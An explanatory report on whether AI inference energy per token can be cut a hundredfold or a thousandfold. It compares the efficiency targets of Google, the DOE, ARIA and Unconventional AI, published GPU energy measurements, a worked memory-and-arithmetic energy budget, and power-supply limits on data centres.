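# Cutting the energy per token of AI inference a hundredfold or a thousandfold, and whether non-von Neumann hardware can do it

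## Who wants energy per token cut a thousandfold, and what exactly do they promise?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model after it has been trained is called inference. Each token of output takes electrical energy, measured in joules (a one-watt device uses one joule per second). Several companies and public agencies have set out to cut this energy per token, or a related quantity, a thousandfold. Some are mainly improving the computers they already have, while others want to replace the basic layout of the computer.

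### How a model produces a token

Training a large model produces hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies these by the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic, but they still have to keep all the weights in memory.

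Inference has two phases that load the hardware differently. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process its tokens in parallel, fetching each weight from memory once and applying it to, say, a thousand tokens. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it, and the chip has to fetch the weights again at every step. To serve a single user with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes for every token of the answer, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition per read.

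Operators reduce this memory traffic per token by batching, i.e., serving many requests together so that they share each reading of the weights. At a batch size of 100, reading the same 70 gigabytes yields 100 tokens. But batching does not reduce the traffic per token from the KV cache, the stored data about earlier tokens ("keys" and "values") that the model reads for each new token to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation. Each conversation has its own cache, which grows as the conversation does. Large batches also tend to make each user wait longer. The same model on the same chip can therefore use very different amounts of energy per token, depending on how the operator runs it.

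### What "non-von Neumann" covers

This fetching follows from the von Neumann architecture, which John von Neumann described in 1945. It separates memory from the processor, so data has to travel between them. Today's AI chips still work this way. They keep most of the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor, and only a small working portion in SRAM, the smaller and faster memory on the chip itself. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move from memory to processor per second, often limits decode speed, and moving a weight out of HBM can take far more energy than multiplying by it.

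Non-von Neumann hardware stores and computes in the same place, or lets a physical process do the computing. The term covers very different machines. Bramhavar (2023), in *Unlocking AI compute hardware at 1/1000th the cost*, lists three ways in which natural systems such as brains differ from computers: they typically do not separate computing from memory, they tolerate noise and are not purely binary, and they do not work in discrete time steps. A hardware designer can copy one of these traits without the others. A digital chip with arithmetic circuits inside its memory copies only the first. An analog in-memory chip also gives up exact binary numbers. It represents an input as a voltage and a weight as the conductance of a resistor, so by Ohm's law the current through the resistor is their product, and the currents add where wires meet. A network of coupled oscillators can also do without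 the clock and settle into an answer.

Bramhavar's thesis became a funding programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The teams it chose are taking different approaches, so evidence that one works is hardly evidence for another. According to ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024), the startup Fractile is developing analog arrays that multiply matrices inside memory, while a group at King's College London works on neuromorphic (brain-inspired) circuits. KU Leuven is building Ising machines, networks of two-state elements that drift towards a low-energy arrangement, and Normal Computing wants to use coupled oscillators to invert matrices.

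### Four targets of a thousand

The best-known recent target came from Google. At a staff meeting on 6 November 2025, Amin Vahdat, who leads the company's AI infrastructure, told employees that Google has to double its serving capacity every six months and reach "the next 1000x in four to five years". *As Google eyes exponential surge in serving capacity* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) relays this from CNBC and describes serving capacity as the ability to keep Gemini and other products working for a fast-growing number of users. The target is for output, but it also requires greater efficiency because Google has to grow at roughly constant cost and, "increasingly, the same power", according to remarks from the same meeting quoted in TechRadar's *Google tells employees they need to double their work every 6 months*.

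If Google's power use stayed flat while its capacity rose a thousandfold, the energy per unit of service would fall a thousandfold. But the word "increasingly" allows for some growth in power use. If power use rose tenfold, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would be enough. A Google spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company was relying on "hardware, software, and model optimizations, in addition to new investments". The thousandfold rise in capacity can therefore come from better chips, better code, leaner models and more machines, and doesn't require a new kind of computer.

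The US Department of Energy set the oldest and slowest of the targets. It announced its programme, Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades (EES2), on 12 January 2022, according to its slides (U.S. Department of Energy, 2023). The programme aims to double the energy efficiency of microelectronics every two years or faster, which would multiply it by 1,024 within 20 years. More than 21 organisations had signed up by autumn 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Announces Pledges from 21 Organizations* (2022), and 65 by April 2024, as Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues report in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for 2 Decades (EES2) R&D Roadmap. V1.0 for Compute*. EES2 is an attempt to restore an earlier pace. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *EES2 Pledge*, signatories note that chips doubled in efficiency every two years for more than half a century, until the gains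 from shrinking transistors began to diminish in about 2005.

The pledge sets a deadline of 2040, but two decades from the launch would run to 2042, and doubling efficiency every two years from 2022 would yield only a factor of 512 by 2040. More importantly, the target applies to microelectronics in general. The draft roadmap by Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, covers everything from devices to software, with separate measures for energy per bit, per instruction and per application. A gain in energy per bit may not carry over fully to energy per application. The roadmap examines 55 technologies, none of which would reach the goal alone, and Kaarsberg and Shankar decline to call it a forecast.

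*Scaling compute* (March 2024), ARIA's call for proposals, set a target of cutting the hardware cost of training large AI models by a factor of more than 1,000. ARIA chose training because, as Bramhavar explains, most researchers on AI hardware were already working on inference. In its baseline, 512 of Nvidia's H100 chips completed a training task modelled on GPT-3 in 58.3 minutes. ARIA puts the cost at £4.4 million, excluding network switches, optical cables and cooling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips used at most about 350 kilowatt-hours for that task, or less than £100 of electricity at 25p per kilowatt-hour. The £4.4 million plainly reflects the cost of owning the machines, and cheaper chips that draw just as much power could reduce it substantially.

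The agency has since changed its wording. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026), an article from September, describes the 2024 target as a cut in the cost of *running* large-scale AI, while the programme's main page, ARIA's *Scaling Compute*, refers only to "the cost of AI hardware". The programme deliberately chose cost over energy. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025) says he asked the funded teams whether a hardware measure such as operations per watt should replace cost. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, because they thought hardware specifications miss much of what a technology can do and that cost is the single number that most affects whether anyone adopts it. One of the programme's component targets does include energy, and is for a device to invert a matrix in a tenth of the time and with a thousandth of the energy of the best known alternative.

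ARIA gives no date for the full thousandfold cut. Its programme runs until autumn 2027, but by then teams only have to demonstrate working building blocks and provide an analysis showing that a full-scale system made from them could meet the target. The ARIA call also excludes purely algorithmic advances that would work just as well on hardware already on sale, though Google would count them.

Unconventional AI, a startup that Naveen Rao founded after running AI at the software company Databricks, has made the boldest and vaguest promise. Krishnamoorthy's *The next substrate for intelligence*, a set of company slides for the MLSys conference, gives the goal as "1000x efficiency in 5 years". The slides don't specify a baseline, a task or which parts of the system the figure includes. Press reports give different baselines. The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on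 an oscillator architecture* compares the technology with conventional chips, while Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* (2026) compares it with current systems, which would include memory, networking and perhaps cooling.

Both reports also describe the gain in terms of power, which is energy per second. A machine that drew a thousandth of the power but took a thousand times as long would use just as much energy per token. The company presumably means energy, since it calls energy the most important barrier to scaling AI, but it has not yet stated the promise that way. As of June 2026 it had not built a chip, and its first model, Un-0, ran as a simulation on ordinary hardware.

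### The same number at different speeds

Converting each target into a yearly rate makes them easier to compare. A gain of *G* over *n* years requires a yearly factor of *G* to the power 1/*n*. A thousandfold gain therefore requires a factor of 3.98 a year over five years, or 1.41 a year over twenty.

| Who | When | Quantity | Deadline | Gain per year | What may contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
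| Google | November 2025 | Serving capacity, at similar cost and increasingly similar power | 4 to 5 years | 4 to 5.6 times | Hardware, software, models, new investment |
| U.S. Department of Energy (EES2) | January 2022 | Energy efficiency of microelectronics | 20 years (2040 in the pledge) | 1.4 times (1.5 for 2040) | Everything from devices to software |
| ARIA | March 2024 | Hardware cost, at first of training | None | Not defined | New hardware, and algorithms to suit it |
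| Unconventional AI | 2026 | "Efficiency", undefined | 5 years | 4 times | A new kind of computer |

At the EES2 pace of 1.4 times a year, efficiency rises less than sixfold in five years. A hundredfold gain takes about thirteen years at that pace and a little over three at 4 times a year. Vahdat's two figures are barely consistent, since doubling every six months gives a 1,024-fold gain after five years but only a 256-fold gain after four. For comparison, the chipmaker AMD wants a 20-fold gain in energy efficiency by 2030 and estimates that it had achieved a fourfold gain by mid-2026, with conventional chips.

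Meeting one target would not mean meeting the others. Making today's chips for a thousandth of the price would achieve most of what ARIA asked for without reducing energy per token. If programmers could answer the same questions with a model a tenth the size, Google would be a third of the way to its thousandfold target, counting in orders of magnitude, without buying new chips.

### Four questions to put to any claimed gain

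A claimed gain is a ratio, and the easiest way to enlarge it is to choose a weak baseline. The baseline's software and settings matter as well as its hardware. A new chip will look far better against a graphics processor that serves one user at a time than against the same processor at a batch size of 100. Conventional hardware also improves while the new chip is in development. If conventional hardware kept to the EES2 pace, a machine that arrived in five years with 1,000 times the efficiency of today's would be about 180 times as efficient as its actual competitors. If conventional hardware improved fourfold a year, the new machine would have no advantage. ARIA planned for this by having an outside team re-evaluate its baselines every six months.

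A claimed gain depends on the system boundary, which may be one circuit, the chip, the server or the whole data centre. If a component accounts for a share *f* of the energy and becomes *g* times more efficient, the gain for the whole system is 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*g*). If a new device uses a thousandth of the energy for a job that used to take 90% of the total, the whole system improves by a factor of only 9.9, because the other 10% is unchanged. For a thousandfold gain overall, whatever the new device leaves untouched has to be less than 0.1% of the original energy. ARIA also notes that an improvement in one component may disappear across a whole rack of equipment, or become much more valuable. AMD states its target at the level of the rack.

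Energy per token depends on which model and task the developers ran. A small model uses less energy per token than a large one on any hardware, so a low figure may reflect the model alone. The quality of the output also has to match, especially for analog devices, which compute less precisely. ARIA lets its teams choose their own precision as long as the trained model reaches the benchmark's required quality. The relevant task can also change during a project. Bramhavar recounts that within a year after ARIA chose to focus on training, OpenAI had released models that improve their answers through long chains of reasoning, which moved more of the work to inference. Un-0 generates small images and produces no tokens.

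A promised gain may come from a measurement on working hardware, a simulation, or something in between, such as a measurement on one small circuit that the developers then scale up on paper. When Bramhavar made the case for ARIA's programme in 2023, he cited projected gains of more than 1,000 times for analog and optical matrix multiplication. He acknowledged that physical devices that invert matrices still lacked hardware demonstrations and comparisons with digital alternatives. ARIA has since committed £50 million to a Scaling Inference Lab, which is to install new technologies in racks, run real workloads on them and compare the results with commercial systems. Its first three clusters test older and cheaper graphics processors, mixtures of different accelerators, and optical switches between chips.

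## How much energy does a token take today, and where does it go?

Current AI chips that serve many users at once use between about 0.15 joules and a few joules per token for a large open model. The range is wide mainly because operators run the same chips in very different ways and people who publish figures count different things. Most of the energy goes into moving data and powering chips that are idle until data arrives. Arithmetic usually takes a much smaller share.

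### Current measurements

In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (January 2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues measured the energy use of 46 models in 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200. They ran the language models on vLLM, a common open-source program for serving models. Once the batch was full, they measured the energy that the graphics processors (GPUs) used and divided it by the number of tokens generated. Their figures leave out the rest of the server and the cooling.

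Their clearest example is Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, running on a single B200. In conversation, with 512 requests in the batch, it took 0.151 J per token. On graduate-level science questions, where the model reasons at length before answering, it took 0.312 J. The reasoning answers averaged 7,035 tokens, against 627 in conversation, and their KV caches left room for only 128 requests. The smaller batch explains part of the difference, but conversation with a batch of 128 still took only 0.209 J per token. The remaining 0.1 J must come mostly from reading the longer caches, since both tasks use the same weights and spread each reading of them over 128 requests. A whole answer took 95 J in conversation and 2,192 J in reasoning.

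SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs a public benchmark called InferenceX. Its test recipes and logs are open, and the firm repeats a test whenever the software or hardware changes, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* compares the two chips on a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, at 8-bit precision, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. It gives tokens per second per megawatt, which converts to joules per token by dividing a million by that number, since a megawatt is a million joules per second. At 45 tokens a second per user, the B200 uses 0.33 J per token and the H100 uses 1.85 J. At 97 tokens a second per user, the B200 uses 1.2 J and the H100 uses 8.9 J.

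SemiAnalysis evidently calculated these figures by assigning each chip a fixed share of the facility's power, including cooling and power delivery, whatever the chip actually draws. Dividing the page's throughput per chip by its throughput per megawatt gives 1.71 kilowatts for each B200 at every speed, and about 1.37 kilowatts for each H100. The firm also publishes some figures from the chips' own power sensors, but its glossary entry *Energy per token* warns that the two kinds are not interchangeable. The comparison divides the energy among input and output tokens alike, and this workload has about eight input tokens for each output token. Attributing all the energy to the output tokens, as Chung and colleagues do, would raise the figure from 0.33 J to nearly 3 J.

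The two sources also report different energy savings from the newer chip. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the B200 needs between a fifth and an eighth of the H100's energy. Chung and colleagues compared the chips at the same delay between tokens and found a median saving of only 35% for language models, with results ranging from 53% more energy to 82% less. The 82% saving, for a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, is close to SemiAnalysis's result for DeepSeek R1. Large models probably gain most because the B200's bigger memory allows much larger batches.

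Google reports that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps takes 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 J (Mytton, *Energy use of AI inference*). AI chips use 58% of this, and the rest goes to ordinary processors and memory, spare machines, and data-centre overheads such as cooling. Google gives no token count, so outsiders can't calculate the exact energy per token. If the median answer had 300 tokens, as Microsoft researchers have assumed for a standard query, each token would take 2.9 J, including 1.7 J for the AI chips. If it had 600, both numbers would halve.

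| Source | Hardware and model | Setting | What the figure counts | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | One B200, Qwen 3 32B | Conversation, batch size 512 | GPU only, output tokens | 0.15 |
| Chung and colleagues | One B200, Qwen 3 32B | Reasoning, batch size 128 | GPU only, output tokens | 0.31 |
| Chung and colleagues | Four B200s, Qwen 3 235B | Reasoning, most efficient batch size | GPU only, output tokens | About 0.4 |
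| SemiAnalysis | B200, DeepSeek R1 | 45 tokens/s per user, about 365 requests at once | Facility power, all tokens | 0.33 |
| SemiAnalysis | B200, DeepSeek R1 | 97 tokens/s per user, about 118 requests | Facility power, all tokens | 1.2 |
| SemiAnalysis | H100, DeepSeek R1 | 45 tokens/s per user, about 132 requests | Facility power, all tokens | 1.85 |
| SemiAnalysis | H100, DeepSeek R1 | 97 tokens/s per user, about 17 requests | Facility power, all tokens | 8.9 |
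| Google, via Mytton | Google's machines, Gemini | Median text prompt | Whole data centre | Unknown (864 J per prompt) |

### Why published figures differ more than tenfold

Serving speed can make a larger difference than the choice of chip. In one configuration from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second, because faster answers require smaller batches. If each GPU's share of the power stays fixed, energy per token on the same hardware rises about thirtyfold. Chung and colleagues measured actual GPU energy, which falls somewhat when a chip has less to do, and found that larger batches reduced energy per token by a factor of three to five.

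Publishers also differ in which tokens they count. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200* lists results for coding agents on Nvidia's GB300, a later chip than the B200. They work out at 0.026 J per token when each user receives 103 tokens a second, for a model more than twice the size of DeepSeek R1. The newer chip and 4-bit arithmetic explain some of this low figure, but most of the tokens counted probably needed very little processing. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at each turn, with a median length of 140,000 tokens, and the server can take nearly all of it from the KV cache. The page lists about 415 simultaneous sessions, which at 103 tokens a second each could generate about 43,000 tokens a second in total. It lists 82,770 tokens a second for each chip, so most of those must be input. At 234 tokens a second per user, the same system takes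 0.35 J per token.

A third difference is idle time, the main concern of *The problem with energy per token* (2026) by Uptime Intelligence, a data-centre research group. The paper acknowledges the appeal of a common unit but notes that the same cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how its owner configures and uses it. Published benchmarks often come from highly optimised machines running near capacity, while a company with its own AI servers may have uneven demand and long idle periods, according to the summary in Uptime Intelligence's *Interactive AI token energy and carbon tool* (2026). SemiAnalysis's benchmark also runs machines near capacity. In *InferenceMAX* (the benchmark's original name), Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) explain that they limit how many requests are active at once but not how fast they are sent, so the machine never runs out of work.

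In servers generally, idle power makes up about half of total power at 20% utilisation and about 30% at 60%, according to *Beyond AI Energy Wall*, a set of slides from the Swiss university EPFL. If idle power is the same number of watts in both cases, each unit of work takes about 1.8 times as much energy at 20% utilisation as at 60%. A full-load test is still a reasonable way to compare two chips if both get the same load, but it would understate the advantage of a chip that uses very little power while idle.

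Energy per token also depends on how much of the data centre is counted. Chung and colleagues cite figures showing that AI chips use 50–70% of a data centre's energy, so a whole-facility figure should be about 1.4 to 2 times the chip figure. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) measures energy at the server level and below, using a meter for the whole server and sensors on the GPU, CPU and memory, and matches all the readings to the phases of each request.

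Some of the most widely repeated numbers are old or rough. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* quotes an estimate of 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT query in 2024, alongside newer figures of 0.24 to 0.3 watt-hours. Efficiency has improved since 2024, but public estimates have also tended not to account for how efficiently large services run, as Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues argue in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*.

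Speed changes the reported energy per token by a factor of four, counting only output tokens by eight or nine, and the boundary by 1.7. Multiplied together, these make a difference of nearly 60 times for the same model on the same chip.

### Adding up the parts

Engineers can also estimate energy per token from the work that the hardware has to do:

energy per token = overhead × [(weight bytes ÷ batch size + KV cache bytes) × energy per byte + operations × energy per operation + communication + idle energy]

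Of the two memory terms, only the one for the weights shrinks as the batch grows. Each token takes about two operations per weight, plus some for using the cache. Communication covers data sent between chips. Idle energy is the power the chips draw regardless of activity, divided by the tokens they produce per second. The overhead factor accounts for everything outside the AI chips, and Google's 58% share for those chips implies a factor of about 1.7.

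Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but different tokens need different weights, so a large batch may force the chips to read most of the model. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how operators spread the weights over many GPUs (32 in one example) so that the group reads each weight only once for a very large batch. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen model using 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token took only 3.56 times less energy than the ordinary 32-billion-weight model, even though it did about a tenth of the arithmetic.

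*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that adding up parts in this way works. It builds a more detailed version of the formula for the A100, the chip before the H100, using published tests for the energy of each basic operation and adjusting nothing to fit language models. The predictions differed from the measured energy by an average of 3.4% across 84 inference runs on a single chip, and by 6.8% with two to eight chips working together.

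The energy of a single operation or data transfer is measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. For the A100, Karfakis and colleagues use 0.70 pJ for one 16-bit operation in the matrix units. Reading a byte takes 12.7 pJ from the SRAM beside the arithmetic circuits, 37.7 pJ from the larger SRAM cache that the whole chip shares, and 104.9 pJ from HBM. Sending a byte to another GPU takes 64 pJ. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 pJ per operation for the newer H100 and 11.68 pJ per bit read from HBM (about 93 pJ per byte). The two sets of values aren't independent, since both papers rely on the same earlier tests of GPU components.

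On an H100, reading one 8-bit weight from HBM takes about 90 times as much energy as the two operations that use it. At a batch size of about 90, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal energy, and at larger batch sizes the arithmetic takes more.

The 93 pJ includes the energy used to move data across the processor as well as to read it from memory. Karfakis and colleagues attribute only 4.6 of the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit to the HBM itself, and the other 8.5 to moving the data across the processor. Engineers who quote about 32 pJ per byte for HBM are therefore roughly right about the memory stack, but their figure leaves out most of the energy. Making only the memory stack more efficient could save no more than about a third of the energy of each read.

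### A worked example

Consider a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, serving users who have 32,768 tokens of context, or roughly a short book. At 32 pJ per byte, reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes 2.24 J. For a single user, all of that goes into one token. In a batch of 64, each token's share is 0.035 J. The arithmetic requires 140 billion operations per token, and at 0.5 pJ each they take 0.07 J whatever the batch size. (The 0.5 pJ is for 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit operations should take less.)

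The size of the KV cache depends on the model's design. For every token of context, each layer of the model stores one key and one value for each of its "KV heads". The formula in Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, is

cache bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × width of each head × tokens × bytes per number.

With 80 layers, 8 KV heads of width 128 and one byte per number, the cache grows by 163,840 bytes for every token of context and reaches 5.37 gigabytes at 32,768 tokens. This is consistent with the 42.9 gigabytes that Patel and Singh list for a model of this shape with four times the context and two bytes per number. Reading 5.37 gigabytes at 32 pJ per byte takes 0.17 J for each new token, and a larger batch does not reduce this.

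| Joules per token | HBM at 32 pJ per byte (memory stack only) | HBM at 93 pJ per byte (including the path across the chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, one user | 2.24 | 6.5 |
| Weights, batch size 64 | 0.035 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| KV cache, 32,768 tokens | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Total, batch size 64 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Gain if weights and arithmetic cost nothing | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

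With one user, reading the weights takes about 90% of the energy in the table. Reading the KV cache takes more energy than reading the weights once the batch exceeds 13 requests, and at a batch size of 64 it takes most of the total. At that size, eliminating the energy used by the weights and the arithmetic would reduce energy per token by a factor of only 1.6, or 1.3 with the fuller figure for memory.

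Several techniques shrink the cache, and shorter conversations need less of it, so these results apply only to this context length. The cache also limits the batch size. Sixty-four of these conversations need 344 gigabytes of cache plus 70 gigabytes for the weights, more than five H100s can hold.

A separate measurement suggests that even 93 pJ per byte is a little low in practice. *Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026), which proposes an optical device, estimates that the device would use 3.3 to 3.7 microjoules for each earlier token in each layer, 37–43% less than the energy counters on three GPU boards recorded. The GPUs must therefore have used about 5.3 to 6.5 microjoules. If the test model, OPT-175B, stores its cache at 16 bits, it keeps about 49,000 bytes per token in each layer, so the GPUs used roughly 110 to 130 pJ per byte. At that rate, the cache in the worked example would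 take 0.6 to 0.7 J per token.

Idle power is the most likely reason for the higher figure, because a board's energy counter includes it. An H100 can read about 3.4 terabytes a second from HBM, so every 100 watts of idle power adds about 29 pJ to each byte read, even at full speed. *The 1/W Law* (2026) lists an idle power of 300 watts for an H100 rated at 700 watts, which would add 88 pJ per byte. That is hard to reconcile with the readings from the three boards, so the 300 watts may include some of the power used to serve a model.

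Real systems often leave the memory idle. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, and it may wait while the CPU launches the next one. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that an H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, spent less than half its time running programs when it generated 1,000-token answers without software that groups these launches. Lowering the chip's clock speed saved energy without slowing token generation, because the slower programs filled some of the gaps.

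Small batches waste arithmetic as well. Matrix units work on blocks of a fixed size, and if a batch is too small to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running an 8-billion-weight model at batch sizes of 32 or less performed up to 64 times as many operations as the model needed. The padding used up to a fifth of the energy, excluding idle power.

Overheads like these can cancel an expected saving. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes to read, so the simple formula predicts a clear energy saving. But at batch sizes of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues found that the 8-bit version used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. Converting numbers between formats took extra work, and the GPU was underused more of the time. At batch sizes from 65 to 256, the 8-bit version used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons,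 but the median saving was only 11%.

Communication between chips adds little energy directly. If eight GPUs share the 70-billion-weight model in the usual way, they combine their partial results twice in each layer. Each exchange combines 8,192 two-byte numbers, so about 37 megabytes cross the links for each token. At 64 pJ per byte, that takes 0.002 J. Waiting uses more energy, because each GPU still draws power while it pauses for the others to finish. Karfakis and colleagues found that such delays added to the idle energy in their multi-chip tests.

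The conversation results for Qwen 3 32B, 0.209 J per token at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 J at 512, allow a rough check on this. If each step uses a fixed amount of energy plus an equal amount for every request, these results imply about 9.9 J per step and 0.13 J per request. Reading the model's 64 gigabytes of 16-bit weights at 93 pJ per byte would take 6 J of the fixed amount, leaving about 4 J for idle power and inefficiency. This estimate rests on only two measurements, and it applies the H100's energy per byte to a B200. But it suggests that batches larger than 512 would save little, because about 0.13 J of the 0.151 J is energy that each request adds regardless of batch size.

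### One cause of slow memory and high energy use

Moving data limits both the speed and the energy efficiency of decode. To send a bit along a wire, a circuit has to charge or discharge the wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. Distance also restricts bandwidth, because connections between chips need much more room than wires within a chip, and HBM connections have to fit along the edge of the processor. Designers of very different machines therefore all try to bring the weights closer to the arithmetic.

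Low bandwidth also raises energy use indirectly, because the processor draws idle power while it waits for data. Patel and Singh treat bandwidth and data-movement energy as two parts of one problem, the "memory wall".

Increasing memory bandwidth does not necessarily save much energy. Karfakis and colleagues modelled a cluster of A100s with twice the memory bandwidth but the same energy use per byte. If the operator changed nothing else, the saving was at most 6%, because the chips moved the same number of bytes and only finished sooner. When the operator also chose a new batch size and a new way of dividing the model between chips, the saving in decode rose to 26%. Doubling the arithmetic speed saved slightly more, 31%, because it allowed larger batches within the same limit on delay. Memory types with equal bandwidth can also differ in energy use. In the same researchers' comparison, GDDR7,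 the memory on ordinary graphics cards, took 18.5 pJ per bit, against 13.1 for HBM.

On an H100, reading an 8-bit weight from memory takes about 90 times as much energy as an arithmetic operation, and batching spreads the energy of each read over many tokens. Some popular accounts exaggerate how much energy removing data movement could save. Patel and Singh repeat a well-known comparison in which a memory access takes 1,300 to 2,600 pJ and an arithmetic operation only a few, a ratio of about a thousand, but those numbers describe a much older generation of chips and an access that fetches eight bytes.

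### What a partial saving is worth

The rule for partial savings explains the result of the worked example. For a device that cuts a share *f* of the energy by a factor *s*,

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

The same rule applied to speed is called Amdahl's law. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* approaches zero, so the gain cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). For the 70-billion-weight model at a batch size of 64, weights and arithmetic make up 38% of the energy with HBM at 32 pJ per byte, so improving them alone can reduce the total energy by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6.

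A hundredfold cut in energy per token requires a device that affects at least 99% of the energy. At exactly 99%, the device would have to use no energy. At 99.5%, it would have to be 199 times as efficient as the hardware it replaces, and at 99.9%, 111 times. Beyond a certain point, widening the share of energy that the device affects helps much more than improving the device itself.

The share *f* depends on the workload as well as the device. The next table shows the overall gain in the same model if reading weights and doing arithmetic took no energy. HBM is set at 32 pJ per byte, and communication, idle power and overhead are excluded.

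| | 2,048 tokens of context | 32,768 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 216 times | 14 times |
| Batch size 64 | 11 times | 1.6 times |

A developer who tested such a device with one user and a short prompt could truthfully report a more than hundredfold gain, while an operator running 64 long conversations at once would see energy per token fall by less than half. With the fuller figure of 93 pJ per byte, the two gains for one user hardly change, but those for the batch of 64 fall to 6.5-fold and 1.3-fold.

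Energy used outside the AI chips also limits the possible gain. The chips account for 58% of the energy of Google's median Gemini prompt, so if they used none and everything else stayed the same, the gain would be a factor of 2.4. In practice it would be somewhat larger, because chips that use less power also need less cooling and lose less power in conversion. But for a hundredfold gain, the ordinary processors, their memory, the spare machines and the building's overheads would together have to fall from 42% of today's energy to less than 1%.

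## Will energy limit AI inference before memory or chip production does?

Energy probably won't be the first limit for the industry as a whole in the next year or two. In 2026 the biggest buyers of AI hardware reported expensive memory and late deliveries more than a lack of electricity, though power was already holding back particular sites and regions. After about 2028 the answer depends on how fast power plants and chip factories can expand, and informed estimates of that differ widely.

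### The case for energy

In June 2026, Naveen Rao told TechCrunch that "AI scaling is hard because of energy," and The Next Web reports that he expects power to be the fundamental limit in the next few years. He has a stake in this, since his startup, Unconventional AI, plans to sell inference from its own low-power machines, but the reasoning is sound. Every token takes energy, and a data centre can draw only as much power as its grid connection or its own generators allow. Once the chips use all of it, the owner can produce more tokens only by using less energy on each one or by getting more power, which may take years.

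*Position* (2026), a paper from universities in Hong Kong and mainland China, turns this into a formula. It proposes treating inference as "energy-to-token production", with two ceilings on output:

tokens per second = utilisation × the smaller of (computing speed ÷ computation per token) and (power for the machines ÷ energy per token).

Suppose a site has 100 megawatts for its machines, and each chip, with its share of the server and network, draws 2 kilowatts when busy. The site can power 50,000 chips. If the owner has only 40,000, more power would not raise output. If the owner has 60,000, 10,000 sit idle for lack of power. Halving the energy per token without slowing the chips would let all 60,000 run and raise output by 20%. A thousandfold cut would also raise it by only 20%, because the owner would have no more chips to run.

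The paper also gives a test for which ceiling applies. The test divides the site's power by its computing speed and compares the result with the energy the workload uses per operation. If the site has less than the workload needs, power is scarce. The result depends heavily on which speed is used. An H100 at 700 watts and its advertised peak speed has about 0.35 picojoules available per operation, while a 65-billion-weight model at 3.5 J per token uses about 27. By that measure, nearly every site would look short of power. But real chips run far below their peak, and the paper shows that the same hardware can count as short of computing capacity when the test uses the speed achieved in service, which the paper recommends.

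The formula in *Position* is more useful than its claim that some regions have already reached their power ceiling. The support for that claim is thin. It relies partly on differences in token prices between providers, which the paper acknowledges are not causal evidence.

*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), provides better evidence. Its central projection is that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, with consumption at AI-focused centres tripling. Investment has boomed since the agency's projection a year earlier, but the new projection is close to the old one because bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely. Grid connections are slow, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up with orders for gas turbines, which rose 70% in 2025.

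American developers have responded by planning on-site gas-fired generators, but only about a fifth of these projects have begun clearing land or building. A site that makes its own power needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand to stay reliable as the load swings. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply perhaps 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre demand by 2030.

The queues elsewhere look even worse on paper. According to the IET, the engineers' professional body, 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together require 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Developers will not build all of them, so the figure is a better measure of the queue's length than of future consumption. Public opposition is another obstacle, which money may not remove. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a survey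 in which three-quarters of Americans opposed new data centres in their communities.

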